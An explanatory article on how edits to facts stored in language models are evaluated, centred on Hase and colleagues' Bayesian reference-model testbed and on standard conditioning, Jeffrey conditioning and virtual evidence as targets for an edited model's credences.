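# Bayesian reference models as ground truth for evaluating edits to language models

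## What an edit to a language model is and why its correct result is hard to label

Model editing means changing a fact stored in a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Any factual knowledge it has is in its weights, the numerical values that training adjusts. Some of that knowledge is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed methods for inserting new facts one at a time or in batches.

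Telling whether an edit has worked is difficult because facts depend on one another. If an edit changes where someone studied from a medical school to a school of architecture, the model's prediction of that person's occupation should presumably shift too, but no reference work records by how much. Bayesian reference models are a proposed way to compute the size of that shift with probability theory.

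### From a fact to a change in the weights

Most work on editing writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit request is an instruction to make the model hold a new triple, usually one with the same subject and relation but a different object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of changing the Space Needle's location to Paris. GPT originally completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and the edited model should complete it with "Paris".

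Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), makes the change in a single layer of the network. It treats one weight matrix W in that layer as a store of associations: a vector that represents a subject (the key) retrieves a vector that carries what the model has memorised about it (the value). Meng and colleagues first compute a key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging the layer's activity over a set of short texts that end in those words. They then search for a value v\* that makes "Paris" the likely completion, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally they replace W with the matrix Ŵ that solves

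$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

where K and V hold the keys and values already in the store. The constraint installs the new fact, and the minimisation disturbs the old ones as little as possible. Nothing in the formula refers to what else would be different if the Space Needle stood in Paris.

Other editors train the model for a few steps on the new sentence (fine-tuning), or train a second network to compute the weight change. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact at the start of the prompt.

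### The usual scores

Researchers normally score an edit on three measures. Reliability, or efficacy, is success on the edited prompt. Generalisation is success on paraphrases of that prompt. Locality, or specificity, is the share of unrelated facts for which the model's answer stays the same. These measures are several years old, but *HoReN* (2026), which presents an editing method, still uses them.

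Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, to measure all three. One record, reproduced in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), changes Selma Kurz's workplace from Vienna to London. The paraphrase prompts include "Selma Kurz took up work in", and a "neighbourhood" prompt tests whether the model still gives Vienna as Leibniz's workplace. An edit succeeds on a prompt about Kurz if the model gives London a higher probability than Vienna. On the Leibniz prompt, Vienna must have the higher probability.

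The neighbourhood prompts reveal a failure that the other scores don't measure. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the model rated the new object more probable than the original on 100% of edited prompts and 96.6% of paraphrases, but it still favoured the correct object on only 10.3% of neighbourhood prompts. It had learned to give the new answer nearly everywhere. ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% on the same three measures, and the unedited model scored 83.0% on the neighbourhood prompts.

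These scores show only which of two answers is more probable. A model that gives London 2% and Vienna 1% passes, just as one that gives London 98% does. Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the two probabilities, but they count a larger gap as better, so this measure doesn't define a correct level of confidence either.

The choice of scoring rule can also change which editor ranks first. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared four editors on CounterFact with GPT-J. MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once, came first (0.866) when they compared the probabilities of the old and new answers, but last (0.312) when they checked, token by token, whether the new answer was the model's top choice.

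### Consequences that follow with certainty

None of the three scores covers other facts that should change as a result of the edit. Two benchmarks introduced in 2023 were meant to test these.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a set of several thousand edits with test questions about related facts. They took the facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and used only 54 relations. For each relation, they listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote a logical rule for working out the new answer. For instance, if an edit gives a person a new mother, the mother's other children become that person's siblings. Other questions combine the edited fact with a connected one, or test whether facts that do not depend on the edit are unchanged.

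Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66% correct across models. In-context editing did better. Results also varied with the subject of the edit. After edits with ROME, GPT-J answered 53.8% of the logical-rule questions correctly for randomly chosen entities but 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to revise.

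The other benchmark, *MQuAKE* (2023), consists of questions that take several steps to answer. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" Both lines of work continue: *ChainEdit* (2025) targets the logical-rule questions of Cohen and colleagues, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests ROME on two-step questions from MQuAKE.

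In both benchmarks a consequence has one correct answer, which follows from the edit and the rest of the database. Even these labels, which should be easy to get right, have contained errors. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, audited MQuAKE and found that edits belonging to one test case often changed the right answer to another. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another relies on his real citizenship. When they applied all 3,000 edited cases of the most widely used subset together, 998 had labels that conflicted with another edit. Conflict rates were higher, up to 76%, when they also tested unedited cases, which the original procedure did not do.

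One rule in RippleEdits gives a person the same mother as a newly added sibling, but Cohen and colleagues also use Prince's mother as their example of a fact that should stay the same when an edit gives him a new sibling. Because half-siblings exist, neither treatment is always correct. A new sibling is evidence about who someone's mother is, so the label should be a probability. The paper's opening example, in which Lionel Messi changes teams, also needs a probability, because his league follows from his team but his country of residence only probably does. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts a given edit should affect.

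### A consequence that nobody can label

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) focuses mainly on consequences of an edit that are likely but not certain. Suppose that zoologists discover a new species, and someone edits a language model to hold that the species is a vertebrate. It is then unclear what probability the model should give to the claim that the species is venomous. The two claims are related, so a locality test that requires an unchanged answer would be wrong, but neither claim logically implies the other.

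Hase and colleagues give three reasons why human annotators cannot supply the number. The answer is not common knowledge, so it takes some expertise to give one at all. Experts may reasonably disagree, because the evidence about known species is incomplete and there may be species that nobody has found. And people are poor at putting calibrated numbers on very uncertain matters. (A person is calibrated if, of all the claims to which they give a 20% chance, about 20% turn out to be true.)

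Dataset builders usually handle noisy judgements by collecting many and taking the mean or the majority vote. Averaging helps when errors are independent and scatter around the truth, but there is little reason to expect that here. If most annotators think of snakes when they read "vertebrate", most of them will guess too high, and the mean will be too high as well, even after adding more annotators who lack the same expertise.

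Averaging also handles real disagreement badly. Hase and colleagues point out that human judgements about whether one statement supports another sometimes fall into two clusters. If half the experts on a panel put the probability that the species is venomous at 5% and half put it at 45%, the mean is 25%, which none of them believes. A majority vote would be a unanimous "no" and would hide the disagreement. Hase and colleagues conclude that there is no agreed method for turning such judgements into one label.

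The same problem arises outside zoology. Another of their examples is an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from another country, so it is unclear what probability an edited model should give to "Obama is American". Many edits that only deny a known fact create the same uncertainty. For example, an edit stating that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves many possible residences.

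### Credences and how evidence changes them

Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree, has a procedure for questions of this form. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The prior is the credence someone holds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is their credence after seeing it. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if a given hypothesis is true.

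The new species can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Say that the prior for "venomous" is 0.20, that 2% of venomous species are vertebrates, and that 6% of non-venomous species are. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(\text{venomous} \mid \text{vertebrate}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.20}{0.02 \times 0.20 + 0.06 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.004}{0.052} \approx 0.077$$

It may be easier to see this with counts. Out of 1,000 species, 200 are venomous and 4 of those are vertebrates, while 48 of the 800 others are vertebrates. That makes 52 vertebrates, of which 4 are venomous. Learning that the species is a vertebrate should therefore lower the credence from 20% to about 8%. (The calculation takes it as certain that the species is a vertebrate. Evidence that is itself uncertain may call for a different rule.)

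The same arithmetic shows why expert disagreement matters. If the share of vertebrates among venomous species were 6% instead of 2%, the posterior would be 20%, the same as before the news. At 12%, it would rise to 33%. Two zoologists who differ over this figure can therefore disagree about whether the model's probability should go up or down.

Older theories of belief revision deal only with full belief, in which a person either accepts a statement or does not, so they can't determine how far a credence should move. Hase and colleagues justify this procedure as the standard for a language model with the usual argument for the Bayesian approach, which is that Bayesian agents can systematically outperform others at prediction, for example in betting. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that the species is venomous and also 0.6 that it is not would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that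 pays a dollar if it is venomous, and the same for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is not. They would spend $1.20 on the pair and collect $1 whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

This argument rules out incoherent credences, but it does not say which prior to start from, and the prior can make all the difference. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about whether all ravens are black. Suppose that every raven seen so far is black and that only one object in the world remains unseen. Learning that this object is a green apple settles the question. If billions of objects remain unseen, the same apple tells an observer almost nothing. So two people can draw different conclusions from the same observation and both be rational, because they started with different background beliefs. To judge whether an edited model has responded well, one would need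 to know what it believed beforehand, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had taken this into account. (Whether language models have beliefs at all is a matter of dispute. For the purpose of scoring, a model's credence in a statement can be taken as the probability that its output gives to it.)

### Computing the answer instead of annotating it

In the published version of their paper, Hase and colleagues describe 13 open problems with model editing and propose a testbed that avoids the labelling problem by controlling the data. They generate the training text themselves, using real names and relations from Wikidata but deciding which properties make which others more likely, and train a small language model only on this text. They then fit a Bayesian model, called the reference model, to the same text. They give each edit request to the reference model as new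 evidence, and its posterior for each related fact is the probability that the edited language model should assign.

The text contains everything there is to know about this world, so annotators don't need any outside knowledge of it. There are also no expert opinions to combine, because the posterior is a single number that anyone can recompute. The drawbacks are that the problem is much simpler than the one developers of large models face, and that the target depends on which Bayesian model is chosen. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that this choice involves many design decisions and that other Bayesian models could reasonably replace theirs.

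## Building a world and a corpus with known dependencies

The testbed needs a world in which some facts are arbitrary and make other facts more likely. Hase and colleagues call the first kind of property upstream and the second downstream. For example, a person's place of study (upstream) can make a particular occupation (downstream) more likely. They describe their corpus as semi-synthetic because the names and relations are real, but they set the dependencies and the noise themselves.

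The basic sentences of this world are bare triples, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". A program generates all of them, so the experimenters know how often each claim appears and why.

### Selecting the facts

The facts come from Wikidata5M, an extract from Wikidata. *KEPLER* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) built it from a July 2019 copy of the database, keeping only entities with a Wikipedia page and a description of at least five words. That left about 4.6 million entities, 822 relations and 20.6 million triples. Hase and colleagues took the first 2 million triples and removed two relations (given name, and location in an administrative territory) and two entities ("human" and "taxon").

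They give no reason for these exclusions, but the make-up of Wikidata5M suggests why they dropped the two entities. Wang and colleagues report that 33.0% of its entities are humans and 7.9% are taxa (biological groups such as species). If "human" had stayed in as an object, it would have been the answer to a large share of "instance of" questions. People remain in the data as subjects.

Hase and colleagues then kept only relations that occur alongside another relation at least 1,000 times, so that there were enough examples to learn how one depends on the other. From these, they took the ten that co-occur most often.

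Finally, they allowed one object for each subject and relation. Where Wikidata lists several occupations for a person, they kept an arbitrary one. Elsewhere in the paper they criticise CounterFact for treating "actor" as the single answer for Tom Hanks's profession, when a Google search lists 13. Their own world avoids this problem because the corpus alone defines each person's occupation. The resulting knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations, contains 160,000 facts.

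### Pairing the relations

To decide which relations should depend on which, Hase and colleagues computed how often each pair of relations occurs for the same subject and put the rates in a 10 × 10 matrix. They then used a linear program, an optimisation with a linear goal and linear constraints, to choose pairs with the highest total rate of co-occurrence. Each of the ten relations ended up in exactly one pair:

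| Upstream relation | Downstream relation |
|---|---|
| educated at | occupation |
| place of birth | citizenship |
| position | sports team |
| sport | located in time zone |
| instance of | country |

Place of birth and citizenship make an obvious pair. "Instance of" and "country" look odd at first, but Wikidata has many country-specific types, such as "commune of France", and these do predict a country. A player's position narrows down the sport, and so rules out many teams, but says little about which team within that sport. (The paper also uses the example of an athlete whose position changes to striker and who is therefore more likely to play soccer or field hockey. That would be a dependence of sport on position, which is not among the five.)

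The link from sport to time zone is the hardest to defend as a claim about the real world. It may have arisen from the co-occurrence matrix, which measures how often Wikidata records both relations for the same subject. Two relations can often appear together even if the value of one does not help predict the value of the other. Pairing relations to maximise total co-occurrence can also leave a weak pair once the others have been matched. Co-occurrence rates do not determine which relation in a pair should be upstream. Hase and colleagues say they defined the dependencies manually.

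The pairs don't have to be sensible for the test to work. If the generator makes time zone depend on sport, an edit to a subject's sport should shift the model's prediction of the subject's time zone. The language model has no outside knowledge that would conflict with this rule. The names, relations and raw frequencies come from the real world, but the dependency structure is invented. It consists of five separate dependencies, with no chains and no property that depends on two others. Citizenship, for example, depends only on place of birth.

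A fully synthetic world also drops the names. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) trained language models on samples from randomly generated networks of 100 variables, called X0 to X99.

### How the generator draws a sentence

The generator picks a subject s from the graph, then a relation r that Wikidata records for that subject, and then draws an object o at random:

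$$o \sim p(o \mid s, r, u)$$

Here u is the subject's upstream property for the relation r, if the graph contains one. The distribution p takes one of two forms, depending on whether the graph contains u.

Suppose the graph has two facts about an invented person, Mira Holt: she studied at Northgate School of Architecture, and she is an engineer. No relation is upstream of "educated at", so the generator chooses her school from only two objects, the true one and a randomly picked distractor, say Easton College. The true object must have a probability of at least 0.6. If it is exactly 0.6, Easton has the other 0.4.

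Her occupation does have an upstream property, Northgate. In this case the generator ignores who she is and uses the occupations of everyone in the graph who studied there. Say that 40% of them are architects, 30% engineers, 20% lecturers and 10% politicians. The most common object must again have a probability of at least 0.6, so the generator raises "architect" from 0.4 to 0.6 and shrinks the rest to fit. Hase and colleagues do not print a formula for this step, but if the other objects keep their proportions, then for each of them

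$$p'(o) = 0.4 \times \frac{p(o)}{1 - p(\text{architect})}$$

which gives 0.20 for engineer, 0.13 for lecturer and 0.07 for politician.

In the generated world, the correct object for a downstream fact is the most probable one given the upstream property. Mira Holt therefore counts as an architect, like every other Northgate graduate whose occupation the corpus covers, and her real occupation becomes a minority answer. This rule makes the fact predictable, but it also means that some of the "true" facts in the corpus contradict Wikidata.

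About 20% of the facts have a known upstream property. The other 80% are basic facts that a language model can only memorise. They include every fact about an upstream relation, such as a place of education. They also include downstream facts about subjects whose upstream property is missing from the graph, such as the occupation of someone whose school isn't in Wikidata.

### Ten sentences per fact

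For each subject and relation, the generator draws ten objects and writes ten sentences. At least six of the ten must name the correct object, so the generator discards draws that break this rule and draws again (rejection sampling).

Hase and colleagues want a corpus that a language model can memorise exactly. If the correct object is always the most frequent continuation of "Mira Holt occupation", a model that has learned the frequencies will give it the highest probability, and the experimenters can score the model's answers as right or wrong. Random draws alone would not guarantee that the correct object is the most frequent. If a fact has two possible objects and the true one has a probability of 0.6, then in ten independent draws the true object is more frequent 63% of the time, the two tie 20% of the time, and the distractor is more frequent 17% of the time. A language model could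 therefore give a wrong answer because it had learned the corpus frequencies accurately.

After rejection, the sentences no longer follow the stated distribution. Requiring at least six of the ten draws to name the correct object raises that object's average share. At a stated probability of 0.6, the average share is about 0.695, and at 0.8 it is 0.81, so the effect shrinks as the stated probability rises. The draws are also no longer independent. If the first four sentences about Mira Holt's education name Easton College, the remaining six have to name Northgate.

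Together, the two adjustments make the dependencies much stronger than those in Wikidata. In the example, 40% of Northgate's graduates in the graph are architects. The minimum probability raises this to 60%, and rejection sampling raises it to about 70% in the corpus's sentences.

This doesn't make the testbed's answers wrong, because the reference model learns from the finished sentences, not from the stated probabilities. Its estimate for a Northgate graduate will reflect the 70%. The discrepancy would matter to anyone who checked the reference model against 0.6 as the true value. It also means that a model that treats the ten sentences as independent observations, as simple counting does, is slightly wrong about how the data arose.

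The draws for the two relations are also separate. Mira Holt's occupation sentences all come from the distribution for Northgate, her school in the graph, even though some of her education sentences name Easton. A reader who has only the corpus can't tell for certain which school her occupation depends on, and neither can the reference model, which learns from the same sentences.

### Sentences with logical words

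The corpus also contains sentences stating whether a claim is true or false, and sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Hase and colleagues added these to test whether an edit to one claim carries over to other claims that logically follow from it.

Each fact gets ten true/false sentences, whose labels exactly match the proportions in the ten basic sentences. On the most natural reading, if seven of Mira Holt's ten basic occupation sentences contain "architect", then "Mira Holt occupation architect" appears seven times with the label "true" and three times with the label "false". The generator also writes 20 more sentences per subject with "and", "or" and "not". The "and" and "or" sentences include a random claim from elsewhere in the dataset, which may be true or false.

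The table shows what the generator might write about Mira Holt. Jon Reed is another invented subject, whose correct birthplace in this world is Bergen.

| Kind of sentence | Examples | Noisy? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, upstream | "Mira Holt educated at Northgate" (7 times); "Mira Holt educated at Easton College" (3 times) | Yes |
| Basic, downstream | "Mira Holt occupation architect" (7 times); "… engineer" (twice); "… lecturer" (once) | Yes |
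| True/false | "Mira Holt occupation architect is true" (7 times); "… is false" (3 times) | Yes |
| Not | "not Mira Holt occupation architect is false" | No |
| Or | "Mira Holt occupation architect or Jon Reed place of birth Oslo is true" | No |
| And | "Mira Holt occupation architect and Jon Reed place of birth Oslo is false" | No |

The sentences with "and", "or" and "not" always have the correct label, which Hase and colleagues chose in order to make the connectives easier to learn. (Their appendix gives "false" as the label for the negation of a false claim. This looks like a misprint, since such a negation is true.)

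Mixing noisy and noiseless sentences has a side effect that they do not discuss. In the example, the claim that Mira Holt is an architect is labeled "true" 70% of the time, but its negation is labeled "false" every time. A language model that reproduced both frequencies would give the claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation a probability of 0, but the two should add up to 1. Similarly, if two correct claims are each labeled "true" in 70% of their own sentences, a sentence that joins them with "and" is labeled "true" every time, but two independent claims with a probability of 0.7 would both hold only 49% of the time. So a model trained on this text can violate the laws of probability even if it has learned the text correctly.

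### The size of the corpus

The generator picks subjects at random from the graph and writes sentences about them until it has used 100,000 of the 160,000 facts. It groups the sentences into documents of up to ten, all of which mention the same subject, to imitate the way web pages keep to a topic. Hase and colleagues report these totals:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct basic facts | 100,000 |
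| Subjects | 47,000 |
| Relations | 10 |
| Objects | 20,000 |
| Basic sentences | 1 million |
| True/false sentences | 1 million |
| And/or/not sentences | 400,000 |
| All sentences | 2.4 million |
| Documents | 1.26 million |
| Tokens | 204 million |

Ten basic and ten true/false sentences for each of 100,000 facts give the two totals of 1 million. Other figures are harder to reconcile with the description. Twenty logical sentences for each of 47,000 subjects would come to 940,000, more than twice the reported number. Spreading 2.4 million sentences over 1.26 million documents would give about two per document, at 85 tokens each, which is very long for a sentence of this form. If most documents hold ten sentences, there would be about 12 million sentence slots of roughly 16 tokens each. That length is more plausible, but it would mean that the generator uses each sentence about five times.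 The paper doesn't say so, but it matters whether the generator reuses sentences, because the reference model estimates its probabilities by counting them.

The totals also show that many of the dependencies have little evidence. A subject has about two facts on average, out of ten possible relations. If 20% of the facts have an upstream property, the five pairs share about 20,000 facts, which are divided further among all the schools, birthplaces, positions, sports and types in the data. Where the graph contains only one graduate of a school with a recorded occupation, the distribution for that school assigns probability 1 to a single object. All ten sentences about that graduate's occupation then agree, and the rule "people from this school have this occupation" is based on one person.

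## Standard conditioning and Jeffrey conditioning as targets

An edit request specifies a fact but not how sure the edited model should be of it. If the reference model treats the fact as certain, it can update by standard conditioning, the rule that took the new species from 20% to about 8%. If the fact becomes very probable but not certain, the model needs a more general rule, Jeffrey conditioning, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed.

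Hase and colleagues are in the second situation. The edit weight is the number of observations an edit request counts for. In all the results they report, they use the smallest weight that brings the probability of the new fact to at least 0.95, though they also define a fixed weight of 1,000. The target for every related fact therefore depends on what should follow from a credence of about 95% in the new fact.

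### The two rules

Let P stand for someone's credences before an update and Q for their credences after it. Standard conditioning applies when the person becomes certain of a proposition E. Their new credence in any other proposition A is then the old conditional credence:

$$Q(A) = P(A \mid E)$$

Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives the exact conditions under which standard conditioning on E is correct. The new credence in E, Q(E), must be 1, and the credence in A given E must be the same after the update as before, for every A. The second condition, called rigidity, means that the experience changed the person's mind about E but not about what E would imply.

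Jeffrey thought that people often learn something without becoming certain of any statement that captures it. He borrowed an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener is about to play a recording of Shakespeare and knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, each about equally likely. After hearing the voice, the listener is 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something in the sound justified the change, but the listener couldn't describe it in a sentence, so there is no statement E to condition on.

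Jeffrey's rule starts instead from a partition, a set of alternatives E₁, …, Eₙ of which exactly one is true. The experience gives each alternative a new credence Q(Eᵢ), and the rule is

$$Q(A) = \sum_i Q(E_i)\,P(A \mid E_i)$$

Jeffrey conditioning follows from the laws of probability if rigidity holds for every alternative. Any coherent set of new credences satisfies Q(A) = Σ Q(Eᵢ) Q(A | Eᵢ). Rigidity means that Q(A | Eᵢ) = P(A | Eᵢ), so Q(A) = Σ Q(Eᵢ) P(A | Eᵢ). If one alternative gets a new credence of 1, the others get 0, and the sum reduces to standard conditioning on that alternative.

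In the example, A could be the claim that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh, who was married to Olivier. The listener's credence in A is 0.9 if the reader is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud (the numbers are invented). The overall credence in A starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 after the recording. The voice is evidence only about who is reading, so the two conditional credences stay the same.

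In *Updating Subjective Probability*, Diaconis and Zabell (1982) state the same condition and describe a case in which it holds automatically. Three yes/no trials have eight possible sequences of results, which fall into four groups by number of successes. A person who thinks, both before and after the update, that the order of results carries no information must give equal probability to all the sequences within a group. Probabilities conditional on a group then can't change, and the person only has to choose new credences for the four groups.

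Jeffrey points out that rigidity holds trivially when the partition is so fine that each alternative is a complete description of how things might be, because every other proposition is then certainly true or certainly false given that alternative. But choosing new credences for all those descriptions amounts to setting all of one's credences anew. Jeffrey conditioning saves work only when a coarse partition also satisfies rigidity, which depends on the case. Jeffrey says that neither standard conditioning nor Jeffrey conditioning is always right.

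### An edit weight as a Jeffrey update

Hase and colleagues do not mention Jeffrey's rule in the June 2024 version of their paper, but a short derivation shows that their reference model follows it under one condition.

The reference model works out its credences about a person's school by counting sentences. It starts every school with one imaginary observation, so a school that the corpus never names for that person still has some probability. For a given person, let c(o) be the number of observations in favour of school o, including the imaginary one, and let N be the total over all schools. The credence in school o is c(o)/N. An edit request for Princeton with weight w adds w to Princeton's count and to the total. The new credences are

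$$Q(\text{Princeton}) = \frac{c(\text{Princeton}) + w}{N + w}, \qquad Q(o) = \frac{c(o)}{N + w} = \frac{N}{N+w}\,P(o) \quad \text{for every other school}$$

The edit scales down the probability of every school except Princeton by the same factor, N/(N + w), so if Harvard was three times as probable as Yale before the edit, it still is afterwards.

The model's credence in an occupation is an average over the possible schools, weighted by their credences. Because the other schools keep their proportions, their combined prediction, P(architect | not Princeton), doesn't change. The new credence is therefore

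$$Q(\text{architect}) = Q(\text{Princeton})\,P(\text{architect} \mid \text{Princeton}) + Q(\text{not Princeton})\,P(\text{architect} \mid \text{not Princeton})$$

This is Jeffrey's rule for the two alternatives "Princeton" and "not Princeton".

Take a person whose ten education sentences name Harvard or Yale and never Princeton. If these are the only three schools, N is 13 and the credence in Princeton is 1/13, or about 0.077. Suppose that 10% of Princeton graduates are architects and that the weighted average for Harvard and Yale is 67.5%. Before the edit, the credence that this person is an architect is about 0.63. To reach 0.95 for Princeton, the edit request has to count for 227 observations, since 228/240 = 0.95. The credence in "architect" then falls to

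$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.675 \approx 0.129$$

Standard conditioning on Princeton would give 0.10.

The derivation holds only if the occupation rates for each school stay fixed during the edit, and Hase and colleagues don't say whether their program recalculates them. It might, because they estimate these rates by dividing a person's occupation sentences among the schools in proportion to how often each school appears in the corpus. If the program repeated this step after the edit, it would move about 95% of this person's occupation sentences to Princeton.

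The effect could be large, because many schools in the corpus have few graduates. Suppose Princeton's 10% comes from 2 observations out of 20, and seven of this person's ten occupation sentences contain "architect". Moving 95% of the ten sentences to Princeton would give it 8.65 architect observations out of 29.5, or 29%. Rigidity would fail, and the target would be much higher than 0.129. An experimenter can avoid this by storing the rates before the edit and reusing them.

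### The same update as conditioning on sentences

The update to 0.95 is also standard conditioning, but on a different proposition. The reference model assigns probabilities to future sentences, and its credence in Princeton is the probability that the next sentence about this person's education will name Princeton. Conditioning on the next 227 such sentences all naming Princeton raises that credence to exactly 228/240. The model then assigns probability 1 to those sentences having occurred, but only 0.95 to what they report.

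The same calculation therefore has two descriptions. In the smaller space of possibilities, which contains only schools and occupations, the credence in Princeton moves to 0.95 and Jeffrey's rule determines the other credences. In the larger space, which also contains the sentences that someone might receive, the whole update is standard conditioning.

The descriptions don't always agree. *Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, studies when they do, starting with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3" makes doors 1 and 2 equally likely. But the contestant also learned that the host chose to open door 3, and when the calculation includes how the host chooses, the car is behind door 2 with probability 2/3. Grünwald and Halpern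 call the space of car positions the naive space. Their sophisticated space also includes what the host would do in each case.

For Jeffrey's rule, they prove that the naive and sophisticated calculations agree if, for each alternative (such as "Princeton"), the probability of receiving the observation is the same in every possible world where that alternative is true. This probability may differ between alternatives.

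This can fail with an alumni list. Suppose 10% of Princeton graduates are architects, and a list of graduates includes 90% of the architects and 10% of the others. Finding someone on the list is excellent evidence that they went to Princeton, but it also raises the probability that they are an architect, given that they went to Princeton, from 10% to 50%. An update that kept the old 10% would be badly wrong, because being on the list depends on occupation as well as school.

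Grünwald and Halpern think that the condition seldom holds outside special cases. The testbed is one such case, at least if the extra sentences arise in the same way as those in the corpus. Education sentences depend on the person's school, not their occupation, so among Princeton graduates the sentences are equally likely for architects and engineers. Within "not Princeton", the condition requires that Harvard and Yale graduates be equally likely to be wrongly described as Princeton graduates, and they are, because the generator picks its wrong answers at random. If people mistook Yale for Princeton more often than they mistook Harvard for Princeton, the remaining 5% should shift towards Yale.

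Edit requests don't really arise that way, however. Grünwald and Halpern also require observations to be accurate, so an observation giving Princeton 95% must come from situations in which Princeton is right 95% of the time. Hase and colleagues deliberately contradict the corpus in about half of their requests. An agent that knew this and conditioned on it would have no reason to move to 0.95. The target is therefore what an agent should believe in the hypothetical case where 227 more sentences like those in the corpus had named Princeton.

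### A final credence or the strength of a source

The instruction to hold something "with 95% certainty" has two common readings. It can set the final credence, which is the input that Jeffrey's rule needs. Or it can describe how reliable the new information is, in which case the final credence also depends on the prior.

Virtual evidence, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, uses the second reading. The evidence comes as a likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A source that would name Princeton in 95% of cases where it was the right school and in 5% of cases where it was not has a ratio of 19 to 1. The ratio multiplies the prior odds:

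$$\frac{Q(\text{Princeton})}{Q(\text{not Princeton})} = 19 \times \frac{P(\text{Princeton})}{P(\text{not Princeton})} = 19 \times \frac{1}{12} \approx 1.58$$

These odds correspond to a credence of 0.613. With this as the new credence, Jeffrey's formula gives 0.613 × 0.10 + 0.387 × 0.675 ≈ 0.323 for "architect", more than twice the figure under the first reading.

| Treatment of the edit request | Credence in Princeton | Credence in "architect" |
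|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.077 | 0.631 |
| Certain (standard conditioning) | 1 | 0.100 |
| Edit weight of 1,000 | 0.988 | 0.107 |
| Final credence of 0.95 (Jeffrey) | 0.95 | 0.129 |
| Source with a ratio of 19 to 1 (virtual evidence) | 0.613 | 0.323 |

Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, gives a medical example with an even larger gap. A disease affects 1% of people. A test is positive for 90% of those who have it and for 5% of those who don't. Someone reads a test result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. The probability of disease is 12% with Jeffrey's rule and 3% with virtual evidence. The virtual evidence figure is lower because only about 6% of all tests are positive, so a ratio of 80 to 20 raises the probability of a positive result to only about 20%.

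Jacobs quotes Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche, who explain that Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence differ in how people specify uncertain evidence. For Jeffrey's rule, people state the evidence's effect on their beliefs, which already reflects what they believed before, while for virtual evidence they state only its strength. Jacobs also cites the older labels "all things considered" and "nothing else considered" for the same distinction.

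The two readings also differ on which edit requests should change nothing. Under the final-credence reading, a request to set Princeton to 7.7% has no effect, because the reference model already assigns it that probability, while a request at 50% would raise it to 50%. Under the strength reading, a request at 50% describes a source that is as likely to name Princeton when Princeton is the wrong answer as when it is the right one, so the model should ignore it.

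Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, later contrasted the two rules by what each improves. Virtual evidence raises the expected value of the evidence, meaning that the updated beliefs fit the report at least as well as the old ones did. Jeffrey's rule lowers the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a given distribution and the one that the beliefs predict. (This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.) Jacobs also shows that neither rule is guaranteed to achieve what the other does. In his earlier paper, he had suggested using Jeffrey's rule to correct beliefs and virtual evidence to refine them, but admitted that this advice was vague.

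For model editing, the choice depends on who requests the edit. A developer who has checked a fact and wants a model to reflect it is setting the model's final credence. The model's earlier credence is the error to fix, so it shouldn't weaken the correction. Jacobs mentions a similar arrangement among software agents, in which one agent must replace its credence in a shared variable with the one another agent sends.

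A claim typed by a user is closer to a report from a source. Hase and colleagues list this among their open problems, noting that developers want models to accept some changes and doubt others, but that a typical edit request, such as "The Space Needle is in London", comes with no source, evidence or conversation. They add that existing evaluations don't distinguish when a model should defer from when it should resist. A likelihood ratio would allow that distinction, since the same source would move a well-supported belief less than a weak one.

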